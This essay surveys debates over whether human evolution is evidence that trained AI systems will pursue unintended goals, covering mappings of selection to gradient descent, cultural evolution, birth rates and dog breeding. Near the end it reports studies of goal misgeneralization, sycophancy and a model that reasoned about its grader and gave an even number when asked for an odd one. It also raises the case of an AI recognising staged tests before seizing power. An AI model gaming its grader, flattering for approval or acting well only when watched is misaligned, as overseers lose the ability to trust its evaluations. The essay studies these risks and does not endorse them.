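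Buckman instead compares gradient descent to evolution and learning in context to human learning. A model learns in context when it picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input, while its weights stay the same. Buckman argues that this mapping resolves several puzzles. Training a model on text takes far more words than any person will ever read, and training it on one skill can badly damage another, neither of which looks much like human learning. But a model can pick up a skill from a handful of examples in its input, as a person can. Sourbut also offers this mapping, and says he often used it before reinforcement learning from human feedback became common.

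| In nature | Byrnes's mapping | Buckman's and Sourbut's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Programmers, perhaps with an automated search over settings | Gradient descent |
| Genome | Training code | Weights |
| Lifetime learning | Gradient descent | Learning in context |
| Adult | Trained model | Model that has read its input |

If Byrnes is right, the equivalence theorem compares gradient descent with natural selection, which has almost no role in AI development. But pessimists can make their case without natural selection. In Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a demigod called Ev designs human brains 100,000 years ago so that people will pass on their genes. Ev installs pain, hunger and a taste for sugar, tests the design in Africa and leaves. On returning, Ev finds hormonal contraception, open-world video games and drugs that suppress appetite. Byrnes argues that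 programmers who write an AI's rewards and then let it invent new options may be surprised in the same way.

Programmers do not have to leave an AI unsupervised for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference, but he questions whether people can keep up with an AI that continually invents new options. Neither the theorem nor the history of genes has much bearing on that question.

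Buckman's mapping suits the theorem better because it pairs selection on genomes with gradient descent on weights. Its comparison between a lifetime and a single context fits less well, since a model starts each conversation knowing far more than a newborn, as Buckman acknowledges. But models now often reason at great length before answering, which makes a context a little more like a lifetime, and some people have asked whether this recreates a fast learning process inside a slow one.

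One reply is that training can adjust the weights in response to what the model wrote at each stage of its reasoning, while selection cannot copy an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each chain of reasoning with everything it has already learned about what people value. Both differences are real, but the first matters less when developers reward only the final answer and don't score the individual steps.

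The choice of mapping also depends on how much of human motivation is innate, a question about brains that no result in optimization theory will settle. Byrnes notes that the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role than he does, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes specify most of what people want, selection shaped those wants fairly directly and resembles SGD more closely, but if genes specify only a few rewards and a learning rule, 1a3orn's description is better.

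### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026) built both levels into an experiment. They bred small networks by mutation and selection, but let each network learn the task by gradient descent before scoring it. The score determined a network's chance of having offspring, and the offspring inherited mutated copies of its starting weights, not its learned ones. Selection therefore acted on how well a network could learn the task rather than on how well it performed before learning.

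In one task, the networks had to link items with their attributes, for example a canary with flying. After 4,000 generations, newborn networks were no better at this than their earliest ancestors, but gradient descent trained them to the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without that ancestry.

Midler and Vazquez also trained ordinary networks on the same task, some by mutation alone and some by gradient descent alone. Both groups learned broad distinctions, such as plants from animals, before narrow ones, such as birds from fish. The networks bred for learning learned all these distinctions at once, and after many generations they no longer went from broad to narrow even when trained by gradient descent. Nesting one process inside the other therefore changed the order of learning more than replacing gradient descent with mutation did.

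The second task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. The newborn networks kept the pole up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained networks. But across many possible pole positions, the newborn networks pushed in the same direction as fully trained networks more often than chance would explain. Selection had given them part of a strategy, although it didn't raise their scores.

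These results support CuriousApe11's point that a process that sets the starting state for learning differs from one that does the learning, but they don't show that nesting the two produces unintended goals. Midler and Vazquez trained each network on a task and then scored it on the same task, so what a network learned to do could not differ from what selection favored. They also let mutation act on every weight, whereas a genome can't specify each connection in a brain. A next experiment could train each network to seek sweetness during its lifetime but score it on nutrition, then test what the bred networks had become disposed to seek.

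### How much each process can store and learn

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection and gradient descent by how much information each handles. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is the same amount of information as 5,000 genomes.

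The processes differ even more in speed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection could add only a few bits of information per generation to the genomes of human ancestors. If half of the young survive to breed, their survival conveys about one bit, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If one in sixteen survives, it conveys four bits. Sexual reproduction lets selection sort many genes at once, so the true figure may be much higher.

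Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions of parameters with every batch. By the Oxford Martin essay's estimate, GPT-4 trained on about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments), which gives it about 3 bits of capacity per token. If it used all that capacity, a thousand batches of a million tokens each would add 3 billion bits. At four bits per generation, selection would add 4,000 bits in a thousand generations, or about 20,000 years for humans.

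This contrast is much weaker for reinforcement learning. A model may write 10,000 tokens attempting a problem and then receive only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. This feedback is about as sparse as natural selection's, but the gradient still turns it into a specific adjustment to every weight.

Optimists infer that developers have much finer control than selection ever had, because training on text can convey millions of detailed corrections. This much detail is a good reason to expect a trained model's goals to be less crude than the human sweet tooth, but not to expect the corrections to be right.

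Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson, because they think some of the simple solutions that the narrow genome led to were good ones. Besides real friendship, they give the example of honesty. Selection could not encode a complete guide to lying, and people's ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. A general dislike of lying was a simple solution. Gradient descent doesn't have to take that shortcut, so it could produce a model that is honest only where honesty is advantageous.

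They connect this with a "wild guess" that language models are mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns that overlap a great deal. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in sequence, so it can take at most about 500 sequential steps before it produces a token. They apply the guess only to models from 2024 and point out that reasoning models can take many more steps by building on their own output.

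The genome's size can be only a contributing cause of human friendship, because lions also have small genomes and routinely kill one another's cubs, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention. Most of the explanation must lie in how human ancestors lived. A large number of weights also doesn't imply a weak preference for simple solutions. Some researchers argue that the map from weights to behavior favors simple functions very strongly, however many weights there are. A reader of Buckman's essay suggested that models have so many parameters because dense layers suit the hardware, and that the part that matters is probably much smaller.

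The comparison of sizes also depends on the mapping. If weights correspond to the genome, the genome is tiny by comparison. If training code corresponds to the genome, as Byrnes proposes, the genome is the larger of the two, because the code for training a model usually takes up far less than the genome's 750 megabytes. The weights would then correspond to the connections in an adult brain, which the genome doesn't have to encode. An argument that gradient descent escapes the bottleneck therefore assumes that gradient descent corresponds to natural selection.

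### Why human abilities rose so quickly

The same two-level structure is central to the dispute over Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities leap ahead but its good behavior doesn't carry over. People who expect one cite how quickly humans went from stone tools to Moon landings. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that humans advanced so quickly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

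Pope describes brains as fast learners inside the slow process of evolution. In most species, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, passing on only a slight change in the mix of genes. Midler and Vazquez's experiment worked the same way: a lineage went through 100 passes of learning in each of 4,000 generations and lost the results of all 400,000 passes. Humans are an exception because culture passes on some of what people learn.

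Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, about 120,000 updates per generation remain. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He argues that individual brains had been improving smoothly, and that the sudden change came when their learning began to accumulate across generations.

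AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and much less into searching for better ways to train it. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each one uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the new one, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

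Pope says a jump in AI abilities would have the same cause as the human one only if a developer built an inner learner whose objective does not refer to human values, gave it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thinks no sane developer would do this. He accepts that AI abilities could rise quickly for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research or seeking out their own training data, but he expects those gains to be less abrupt and to give developers time to experiment.

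### Objections to the account of culture

One critic replied that this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals have many ways to pass on what they have gained. Parents teach their young or let the young imitate them, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of the neurons fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do it, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If passing on knowledge brought such enormous gains, it would be strange that no other species had taken advantage of them.

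Before human culture began, the missing ingredient may have been something worth copying. The critic imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits becomes 50 per cent fitter. Animals there could have been imitating each other for ages and still made a sudden leap when one of them found the string. Human culture might have begun in a similar way, as a second evolutionary search that works on ideas. If so, nobody can rule out that AI systems will stumble on something comparable.

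A defender of Pope answered that these other channels are far weaker than speech. Imitation shows how to do something but not why it works, so each generation has trouble improving on the last. Pope's claim could then be that death prevented improvements from building up, even where it didn't erase everything.

That version is more plausible, but it undermines his arithmetic. Suppose apes pass on only one part in a million of what they learn. By Pope's method of counting, that is still 1,200 updates per generation, so apes should also have changed much faster than biological evolution alone would allow. They haven't, so the amount that passes between generations can't be the whole explanation. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the fact that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and then did so independently in several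 places.

Byrnes argues that progress in science or technology requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's account covers only the sharing, which language models already do very well, so it implies that no jump lies ahead. But in January 2025 Byrnes judged that the models available could not, to any significant degree, reject their own mistaken ideas and build lasting knowledge on the rest. He expected systems that could do this to go far beyond existing human knowledge, though probably not within a single training run.

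AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. But Byrnes had treated mathematics as a special case because software can check a proof with complete reliability. He was more interested in fields like law and military strategy, where people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Pope's conditions are too strict. He says an inner learner would be just as dangerous if developers built it by accident, and that it would need only to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not billions of times more powerful. He also thinks AIs that improve AI research would closely resemble humans who improve the education of other humans, the mechanism Pope credits for the human jump. Pope replied that his conditions described only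 a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that a fast rise in ability isn't a sharp left turn unless the system also stops behaving well.

Their remaining disagreement is about evidence. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely have found that reassuring, so the opposite outcome must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope answers that such a history was close to impossible, because once brains could accumulate knowledge through culture, a jump would follow whether or not learning systems generally tend to make one.

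A calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief in such a general tendency, and the tendency would have made the human jump certain. The new belief depends on how likely the jump was without it:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
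| 5 per cent | 83 per cent |

The human case is some evidence in every row, as Mowshowitz says, but almost none in the top row, as Pope says. Mowshowitz agrees that if the jump was sufficiently inevitable, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. Pope's confidence in the top row depends on his account of culture. The apes and the long delay before farming are reasons to doubt that this account is complete, and so to give the top row a somewhat lower chance than he does.

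## What selection produced in humans and domesticated animals

Human history is also the main evidence about goals. The argument's second premise is that people came to want things other than spreading their genes. Writers usually support it by pointing out that people eat calorie-free sweeteners, use contraception and have fewer and fewer children. These facts show that human desires can diverge from genetic fitness, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the two have diverged, or of how often the same thing would happen to other minds.

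### Sweeteners, contraception and birth rates

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that, besides sucralose, the book uses the example of ice cream, which people love although their ancestors never ate it. But neither food shows that human tastes reduce fitness, because a desire for food can stop tracking nutrition without reducing the number of children a person has. Someone who switches to diet drinks to lose weight, for example, may live longer and raise more children.

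Birth rates are more direct evidence. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people...* (2026) reports that fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, and that about 68 per cent of the world's people live in those 131.

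The United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak in 2056 and concludes that world fertility has fallen below replacement for the first time, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the two researchers caution against naming an exact year for this drop, because estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child and the statistics may be off by more.

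Even so, people today have about as many surviving children as people did through most of prehistory, when the human population grew extremely slowly. If it rose from 10,000 to 5 million over 5,000 generations, the average woman had 2.0025 children who lived to have children of their own. She would have given birth to more, but the others died too young. Women today average 2.25 births, and most of the children survive. But people could now raise more children if they tried. A couple who have the money and health to raise six children but choose to have two are giving up a large gain in fitness that few of their ancestors could have had.

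Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, thinks contraception is a poor example because people limited their families long before it was reliable. Foragers often did so by infanticide. Anthropologists estimate that the Ache of Paraguay killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry and feed their children for years, so they have smaller families than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things they want, and still do in a richer world. He also cites a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them.

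This is good evidence against the simple story that people wanted only sex, and that contraception then separated sex from having babies. It is weaker evidence against the second premise. A forager who gave up a newborn may have saved an older child she could not otherwise have fed, so more of her children may have survived. A wealthy couple who stop at one child rarely have that reason. The same way of weighing children against other things can increase fitness in one environment but not in another.

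One of Sotala's critics made this point in general terms, writing that the claim is only that old drives now have different consequences, not that people have suddenly acquired new ones. Drives that specify an outcome rather than a particular action can also lead to unprecedented behavior. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but for almost all of human history they could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease. After people learned how diseases work, they wiped out smallpox within a few generations.

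### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala also disputes the usual wording of the first premise, that selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. He imagines a breeder who wants light-colored moths, and a gene with one version that makes moths light and another that makes them dark. The light version starts with 60 per cent of the gene copies in a group of 100 moths, and the breeder mostly lets the lighter moths mate. Each light copy leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the light version's share rises to 67.5 per cent.

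Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favored each. But the breeder was aiming for light moths, not fitness. A breeder who preferred dark moths would have given the dark version the higher fitness.

In nature, no breeder chooses which traits to favor, and the traits that selection favors keep changing. Light peppered moths were better camouflaged in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then did better, and light ones did better again once the air was cleaner. Sotala argues that selection similarly favored many different traits in human ancestors at different times, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them. People still largely pursue those things.

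The critic replied that these changes are not arbitrary. Moths become darker when dark moths survive better, so survival and reproduction are closer to a constant target than any color is. Reinforcement learning can work similarly. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned partly by playing against versions of itself. Such training can favor a tactic that beats weak opponents early on, then remove it when it fails against stronger ones.

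Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse completely. His example is bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote. While they are rare, the toxin kills their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote too, until the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But a bacterium that stops making a useless toxin still outreproduces its neighbors, so it is more like a player who drops a tactic that has stopped working.

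The argument about AI requires only a drive that arose because of its effects in one environment and persisted in another where its effects are different, whether or not there was a fixed objective.

The proofs assume a fixed fitness function. They can accommodate some changes by treating the environment as one of the function's inputs. For peppered moths, the best strategy is then always "dark where there is soot, light elsewhere", and each environment corresponds to a batch of training data. But decades of soot followed by decades of clean air are less like random batches than like training a network on one task and then another, which can make it forget the first.

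The effects that organisms have on one another are harder to include. In a textbook example that Sotala cites, some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbors and spread. Eventually every plant is a tree, shaded by the others and bearing less fruit than the bushes did. Selection favored taller plants at every step, but average fitness fell.

Sotala later distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker version, that an AI may stop doing what it learned in one context when the context changes. But he rejects the stronger version, that human history is a good reason to expect an AI's behavior to depart almost unrecognizably from what its developers trained. He finds that history mildly reassuring, arguing that training an AI to care about people is like selecting for parents who care about their children, and most parents still care about theirs.

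That comparison leaves out how selection acted on care. Neglectful parents lost children no matter how caring they looked, but an AI that only looks caring may get the highest score from the person or program that evaluates it.

### Success by number of copies

Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence usually turned animals away from reproducing, there should be traces of other clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He thinks it is naive to criticize one detail of the human design, such as people's failure to think about their genes, when the overall score is so high.

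The best reply is that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. One of Cannell's critics described a gene A that gives its carriers an advantage over non-carriers but harms everyone, including the carriers. Suppose that carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone leaves 0.2 per cent fewer for each percentage point of the population that carries A. The gene goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations, by which time the population is shrinking by 12 per cent per generation. Once A passes 45 per cent, the number of copies falls while its share continues to rise. A gene with the opposite effects would die out, although it would have made the population larger.

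Humans do badly if the measure is their genes' share of the next generation, because many people could increase that share, know that they could, and choose not to. Cannell objects that this measure has absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. He also points out that groups and species compete with one another, which favors defenses against such genes. His critic answers that this competition is far weaker than the competition between genes within a population.

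The critic is right about what selection favors, and Cannell is right that the result has not been a disaster for human genes. But the second premise is about what people want, and a large population is not good evidence of that. The population grew largely because people used new food supplies and medicine to keep their children alive, which they had always wanted to do. Birth rates fell when the same people gained other options.

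### Whether a stronger drive would have produced more people

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, also denies that humans are clearly misaligned with evolution. It argues that if something had made people want children much more in the distant past, there might be fewer people alive in 2026, because people built an industrial civilization partly out of other interests, and the population exploded as a result.

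One reader asked how anyone could define such a claim, let alone measure it. Birth rates, by contrast, are easy to measure, and by that measure people do much better than chance but much worse than they could. The author conceded that this was the post's weakest and most speculative argument.

It also has the same problem as Cannell's. Suppose a gene for a stronger desire for children gave its carriers more surviving descendants but, once common, left people too busy to invent anything. It would have spread anyway, because an industrial revolution thousands of years later could not affect which genes spread before it. The growth that followed industry therefore can't explain why the desire for children isn't stronger.

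The author also suggests a more ordinary tradeoff: people with a weaker drive had more time to maintain a community and understand their surroundings, which helped their children survive. This could work through individual fitness. But it would show only that the drive suited the world it evolved in, which pessimists already accept.

The post also argues that humans are somewhat aligned with the spread of their genes, because selection spreads heritable traits rather than particular molecules, and most people want there to be future people who resemble them. But a wish for humanity to continue gives a person's own genes no advantage over anyone else's.

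### Dogs, pugs and tigers

The LessWrong essay that proposed selective breeding as the closer comparison points out that breeders choose how their animals live as well as which ones mate, much as developers choose the text, rewards and environments for training. Its main example is the dog. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the ones that do were mostly bred for aggression.

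The essay also lists physical differences between dogs and wolves, including dogs' smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and strong release of the bonding hormone oxytocin in response to human faces. Even if all of these hold for dogs in general, they are signs of a calm and affectionate temperament, and an animal can have that temperament without wanting what people want. The essay imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humans with owners who play with them more.

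Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also thinks breeding is the better comparison. If breeders selected humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, he thinks the results would probably hold across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the program continuously, it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's.

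Breeders also get traits they did not select for. A defender of the book points out that people who bred bulldogs and pugs for their looks got dogs that have trouble breathing. Frank's formula can describe this. Suppose the flatness of a dog's face has a variance of 1, and its covariance with breathing trouble is 0.5. A breeder who selects only for flatness applies a force of (1, 0), but average flatness and breathing trouble change in proportion to (1, 0.5). Gradient descent has similar side effects because many of a network's behaviors depend on the same weights, so a step that improves one behavior can change others.

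The defender's other example is the tiger. Its orange coat is conspicuous to people but not to its prey, which have trouble telling orange from green. Selection for hiding from prey could therefore produce any coat color that the prey could not distinguish from leaves. Whoever scores an AI may similarly be unable to tell some behaviors apart.

A critic of this defense replied that developers are much better placed than breeders because they can specify billions of examples of the behavior they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English as language models do. The critic agreed that a network may still generalize badly if developers choose the wrong examples, but saw that as a problem with the examples, not as a sign that training could produce almost anything.

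Another objection to the dog comparison is that it ignores how much humans' circumstances changed after selection had shaped them. Foragers had few options. Later humans had vastly more, including the power to remake their surroundings, and found new ways to satisfy old desires. A chatbot that became able to run its own technology and overpower people would go through a similar change, which dogs never have. The objector adds that nobody can properly test how a chatbot would behave after such a change. Similarly, a disloyal general may behave well while he commands one battalion, and if his superiors stage an opportunity for a coup, he may realize it is a test.

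This is a fair criticism of the evidence from dogs, because their good record comes from animals that depend on people. But it doesn't show how likely an AI is to turn on its developers once it has the chance. AI development may combine a breeder with a great increase in options. Human evolution had no breeder and dog breeding had no such increase, so neither is a precedent for the combination.

### What developers can do that evolution could not

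The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks evolution is a fine way to illustrate that a trained system may do something else in new situations. He considers it a bad guide to how difficult the problem is. Evolution was not trying to produce animals that would maximize their fitness in unfamiliar environments, but developers will try to do the equivalent. He adds that they can:

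- observe an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones chosen to make it fail;
- shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, where evolution had to pick among random genomes;
- use interpretability tools to see, at least partly, what is going on inside it; and
- train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely.

MacAskill also objects to the argument that most possible goals are bad. The fact that most possible gunshots would miss a target is little help in predicting where someone who is aiming will shoot.

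Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that developers could train an AI toward a chosen goal, which evolution could not do, but he doubts that they will do it well. At a minimum, he would want them to choose a simple goal that people understand, train the AI in varied and hostile environments, and then test it in strange new ones, starting again from scratch if it failed. He predicts that the company that builds the first human-level general AI will not focus heavily on this. If he is right, the reason for pessimism is how companies behave, and human evolution provides no evidence about that.

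Jeremy Gillen argued that MacAskill had misread the book. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution supports only an early step in the book's argument, that the link between training and an AI's preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within a single training run. The book calls the strange results "complications" and adds that some are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, corrected its own flaws or built other AIs. It relies on these further premises to conclude that removing every complication is unrealistically difficult.

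Gillen says MacAskill's list describes the whole process of developing an AI, so it does not count against the claim about a single run. It could count against the later premises, since wide testing and interpretability would help developers find complications, and detailed shaping would help fix them. But Gillen thinks the odd behavior of existing language models shows that current techniques do neither well enough.

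Other readers found this distinction strained. One asked which items on MacAskill's list could not happen within a single training process, and said the book never separates one run from the rest of development. Gillen explained that he meant SGD running on a training set, without people examining the results and making adjustments. The reader replied that the book should then have explained how its argument applies to training in practice, where people do both. Another reader defended MacAskill's summary, arguing that a reviewer who thinks an argument's supporting premises fail can reasonably describe the argument by its main premise and say that this premise is not enough.

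Whoever is right about the book, the human record supports the early step in Gillen's version. It has little bearing on whether developers can spot and fix complications, because nobody was looking for them in human ancestors or trying to remove them. Gillen notes that the book's chapter on evolution offers only brief examples for the premise about spotting complications and no support for the premise about fixing them.

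Some human complications would also have been easier to spot than others. An observer 50,000 years ago could have discovered the human sweet tooth in an afternoon by offering foragers sucralose alongside something bland and nourishing. It would have been much harder to predict that people with money, schooling and careers would have small families, because no forager camp had those things. Tests like the ones MacAskill describes would have caught the sweet tooth but might well have missed the shift to small families.

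### One species, partway through its history

Low birth rates may not last. In the discussion of Cannell's post, one reader argued that low-fertility populations will dwindle and high-fertility ones will replace them, until people either want children more or become less able to avoid having them. Another replied that culture changes too quickly for this to happen, since the surrounding society influences even communities with strong traditions of large families.

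The disagreement depends on how many children from large families go on to have large families themselves. In a simple model, 1 per cent of people belong to a group whose women have four surviving children each, while other women have 1.6. If all the group's children stay and have equally large families, the group makes up about half the population after five generations. If half of them leave in each generation and adopt the habits of everyone else, the group stops growing, and its share never passes one in six. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* describes a rapid decline of fertility in middle-income countries, which suggests that large families often don't persist from one generation to the next.

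Even if selection eventually raises birth rates again, that offers little reassurance about AI. Selection corrects a mismatch over many generations, as some lineages shrink and others grow. A powerful AI with the wrong goal could do damage long before any comparable process corrected it.

The other difficulty is that humans are only one case. Suppose someone is estimating what percentage of the general intelligences that an optimization process might produce would have goals that depart from the process's objective, and starts out treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. After seeing that humans have such goals, they should raise their estimate from 50 per cent to about 67, and give only a 19 per cent chance that the true figure is above 90. Human evolution alone therefore cannot justify Yudkowsky and Soares's "almost certainly". The calculation also assumes that humans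 are a fair sample of a group that includes AI systems, which the third premise has to establish.

The record is more mixed if we count drives instead of species. Parents' love still keeps children alive, while the taste for sweetness no longer reliably leads people to food that provides energy. But these drives belong to one lineage that went through one great change of environment, so they are closer to a single observation than to several independent ones.

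## What trained AI systems show, and whether evolution predicted it

Arguments from evolution rely on a single case, humans, but developers have trained many AI systems and can test them directly. The tests show which goals and habits AI training produces, and researchers can compare these with what someone reasoning from evolution would have predicted. If such reasoning had often correctly predicted other facts about AI training, that would be a reason to take its prediction of bad goals seriously.

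### Facts with a counterpart in biology

In the 2023 online exchange about whether evolution predicts anything about AI apart from doom, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa listed some basic facts about deep learning that one would expect from evolution.

| Deep learning | Biology |
|---|---|
| A model can fit its training examples too closely and do badly on others (overfitting) | A species can adapt to one niche and do badly outside it |
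| A model trained on one task and then another often loses the first skill (forgetting) | A species that moves to a new environment often loses structures that were useful in the old one |
| Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool most models (adversarial examples) | Some chemicals can poison or sterilize most organisms |
| Training against such attacks makes a model more robust but usually worse overall | Bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics, but ordinary bacteria outcompete them when there are no antibiotics |
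| There is a best learning rate, and rates near it work almost as well | There is a best mutation rate, and rates near it work almost as well |

1a3orn replied that it is easy to find parallels afterwards, and that the test of an analogy is whether it predicts something people don't already know. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and 1a3orn knew of nothing like this in evolution. A later comment pointed out that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA and longer generations, so someone clever could have predicted that the learning rate should fall as a model becomes more complex. That may be true, but if developers had found it best to raise the rate, someone could have cited bacteria that mutate faster under stress.

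1a3orn also argued that similar patterns can have different causes. Kwa had compared "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, with species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. According to 1a3orn, species change quickly because their environment does, whereas a network whose data keep changing in that way usually ends up with a poor solution. Kwa moved this comparison to a list of more doubtful comparisons.

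The remaining parallels are sound but very general. For example, a student who memorizes past exam papers also overfits, though studying is not a form of natural selection. The facts in the table are about skill and robustness, so even if evolution had predicted all of them, that would be little evidence about what a trained system will pursue.

1a3orn thought brains were a better guide than evolution. Ideas about the brain inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a system retrains on stored memories much as the hippocampus is thought to do. 1a3orn knew of no comparable advance from thinking about evolution. One reply was that this test is unfair, because researchers can publish a new design but not a general fact everyone already knows. Sourbut preferred to keep both analogies. He thought brains might not use gradients at all, whereas selection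 more or less does.

### When a measurement replaces an analogy

1a3orn's main point was that even a little knowledge of deep learning "screens off" the comparison with evolution. One piece of evidence screens off another if the second adds no information once you have the first. For example, a falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but once you can see rain through the window, you learn nothing more from the barometer about whether it is raining.

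In practice, screening off is often a matter of degree. The human case raised an estimate of how often trained minds have the wrong goals from 50 to 67 per cent, for someone who began with no idea. If researchers train 100 AI systems of some kind and find that 20 have the wrong goal, the same method gives an estimate for systems of that kind of 20.6 per cent without the human case and 21.4 per cent with it.

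Sourbut cautions that such evidence may not be available in advance. For example, nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Starting from natural selection is reasonable in that case, but today's models are also a starting point, and they have more in common with future AI systems than human foragers do. Evolution is most useful for questions that experiments on current models can't address, such as what happens to a mind's goals after its power increases enormously.

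Three questions matter when applying direct evidence about AI goals to the argument from evolution. The first is whether developers trained a system for one thing and got something else that was only correlated with it. The second is whether evolution gave reason to expect the particular form this took. The third is whether the cause was the optimizer or the reward and data, since the equivalence proofs cover only the optimizer.

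Some bad behavior isn't evidence of a bad goal. In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where the model does something harmful because a user asked for it, from agentic misalignment, where the model acts on its own motives. Only agentic misalignment resembles what happened with humans.

### Coins and compliments

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the goal it was trained for. The best-known examples date from 2022 and involve agents that play simple video games. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

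This fits the pattern of human evolution very well, but anyone who noticed that the coin never moved could have predicted it without knowing any biology. The obvious remedy is to move the coin around. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar failure in a system for detecting pneumonia, which learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. That system had essentially no goals, so this kind of failure is not limited to systems that have them.

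Flattery is a less clear case. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a squirrel's hoarding, and in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they say they suspect that hallucination, in which a model makes things up, has a similar origin. They also write that AIs are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button, "just as theory has predicted for decades".

If developers were training for the user's good, the model learned a correlate of it. But a thumbs-up records the user's approval, and flattery does win approval. On that reading, the model learned exactly what its training rewarded, and the developers rewarded the wrong thing. The human sweet tooth is different, because it also responds to sucralose, which never helped anyone's ancestors survive. Developers can respond to flattery by changing the reward, and they would have to do so whichever optimizer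 they used.

### Models that aim at the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied a more surprising possibility. A model might form beliefs about its grader, the program or person that scores its work, and do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. In one example from late in a model's training, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

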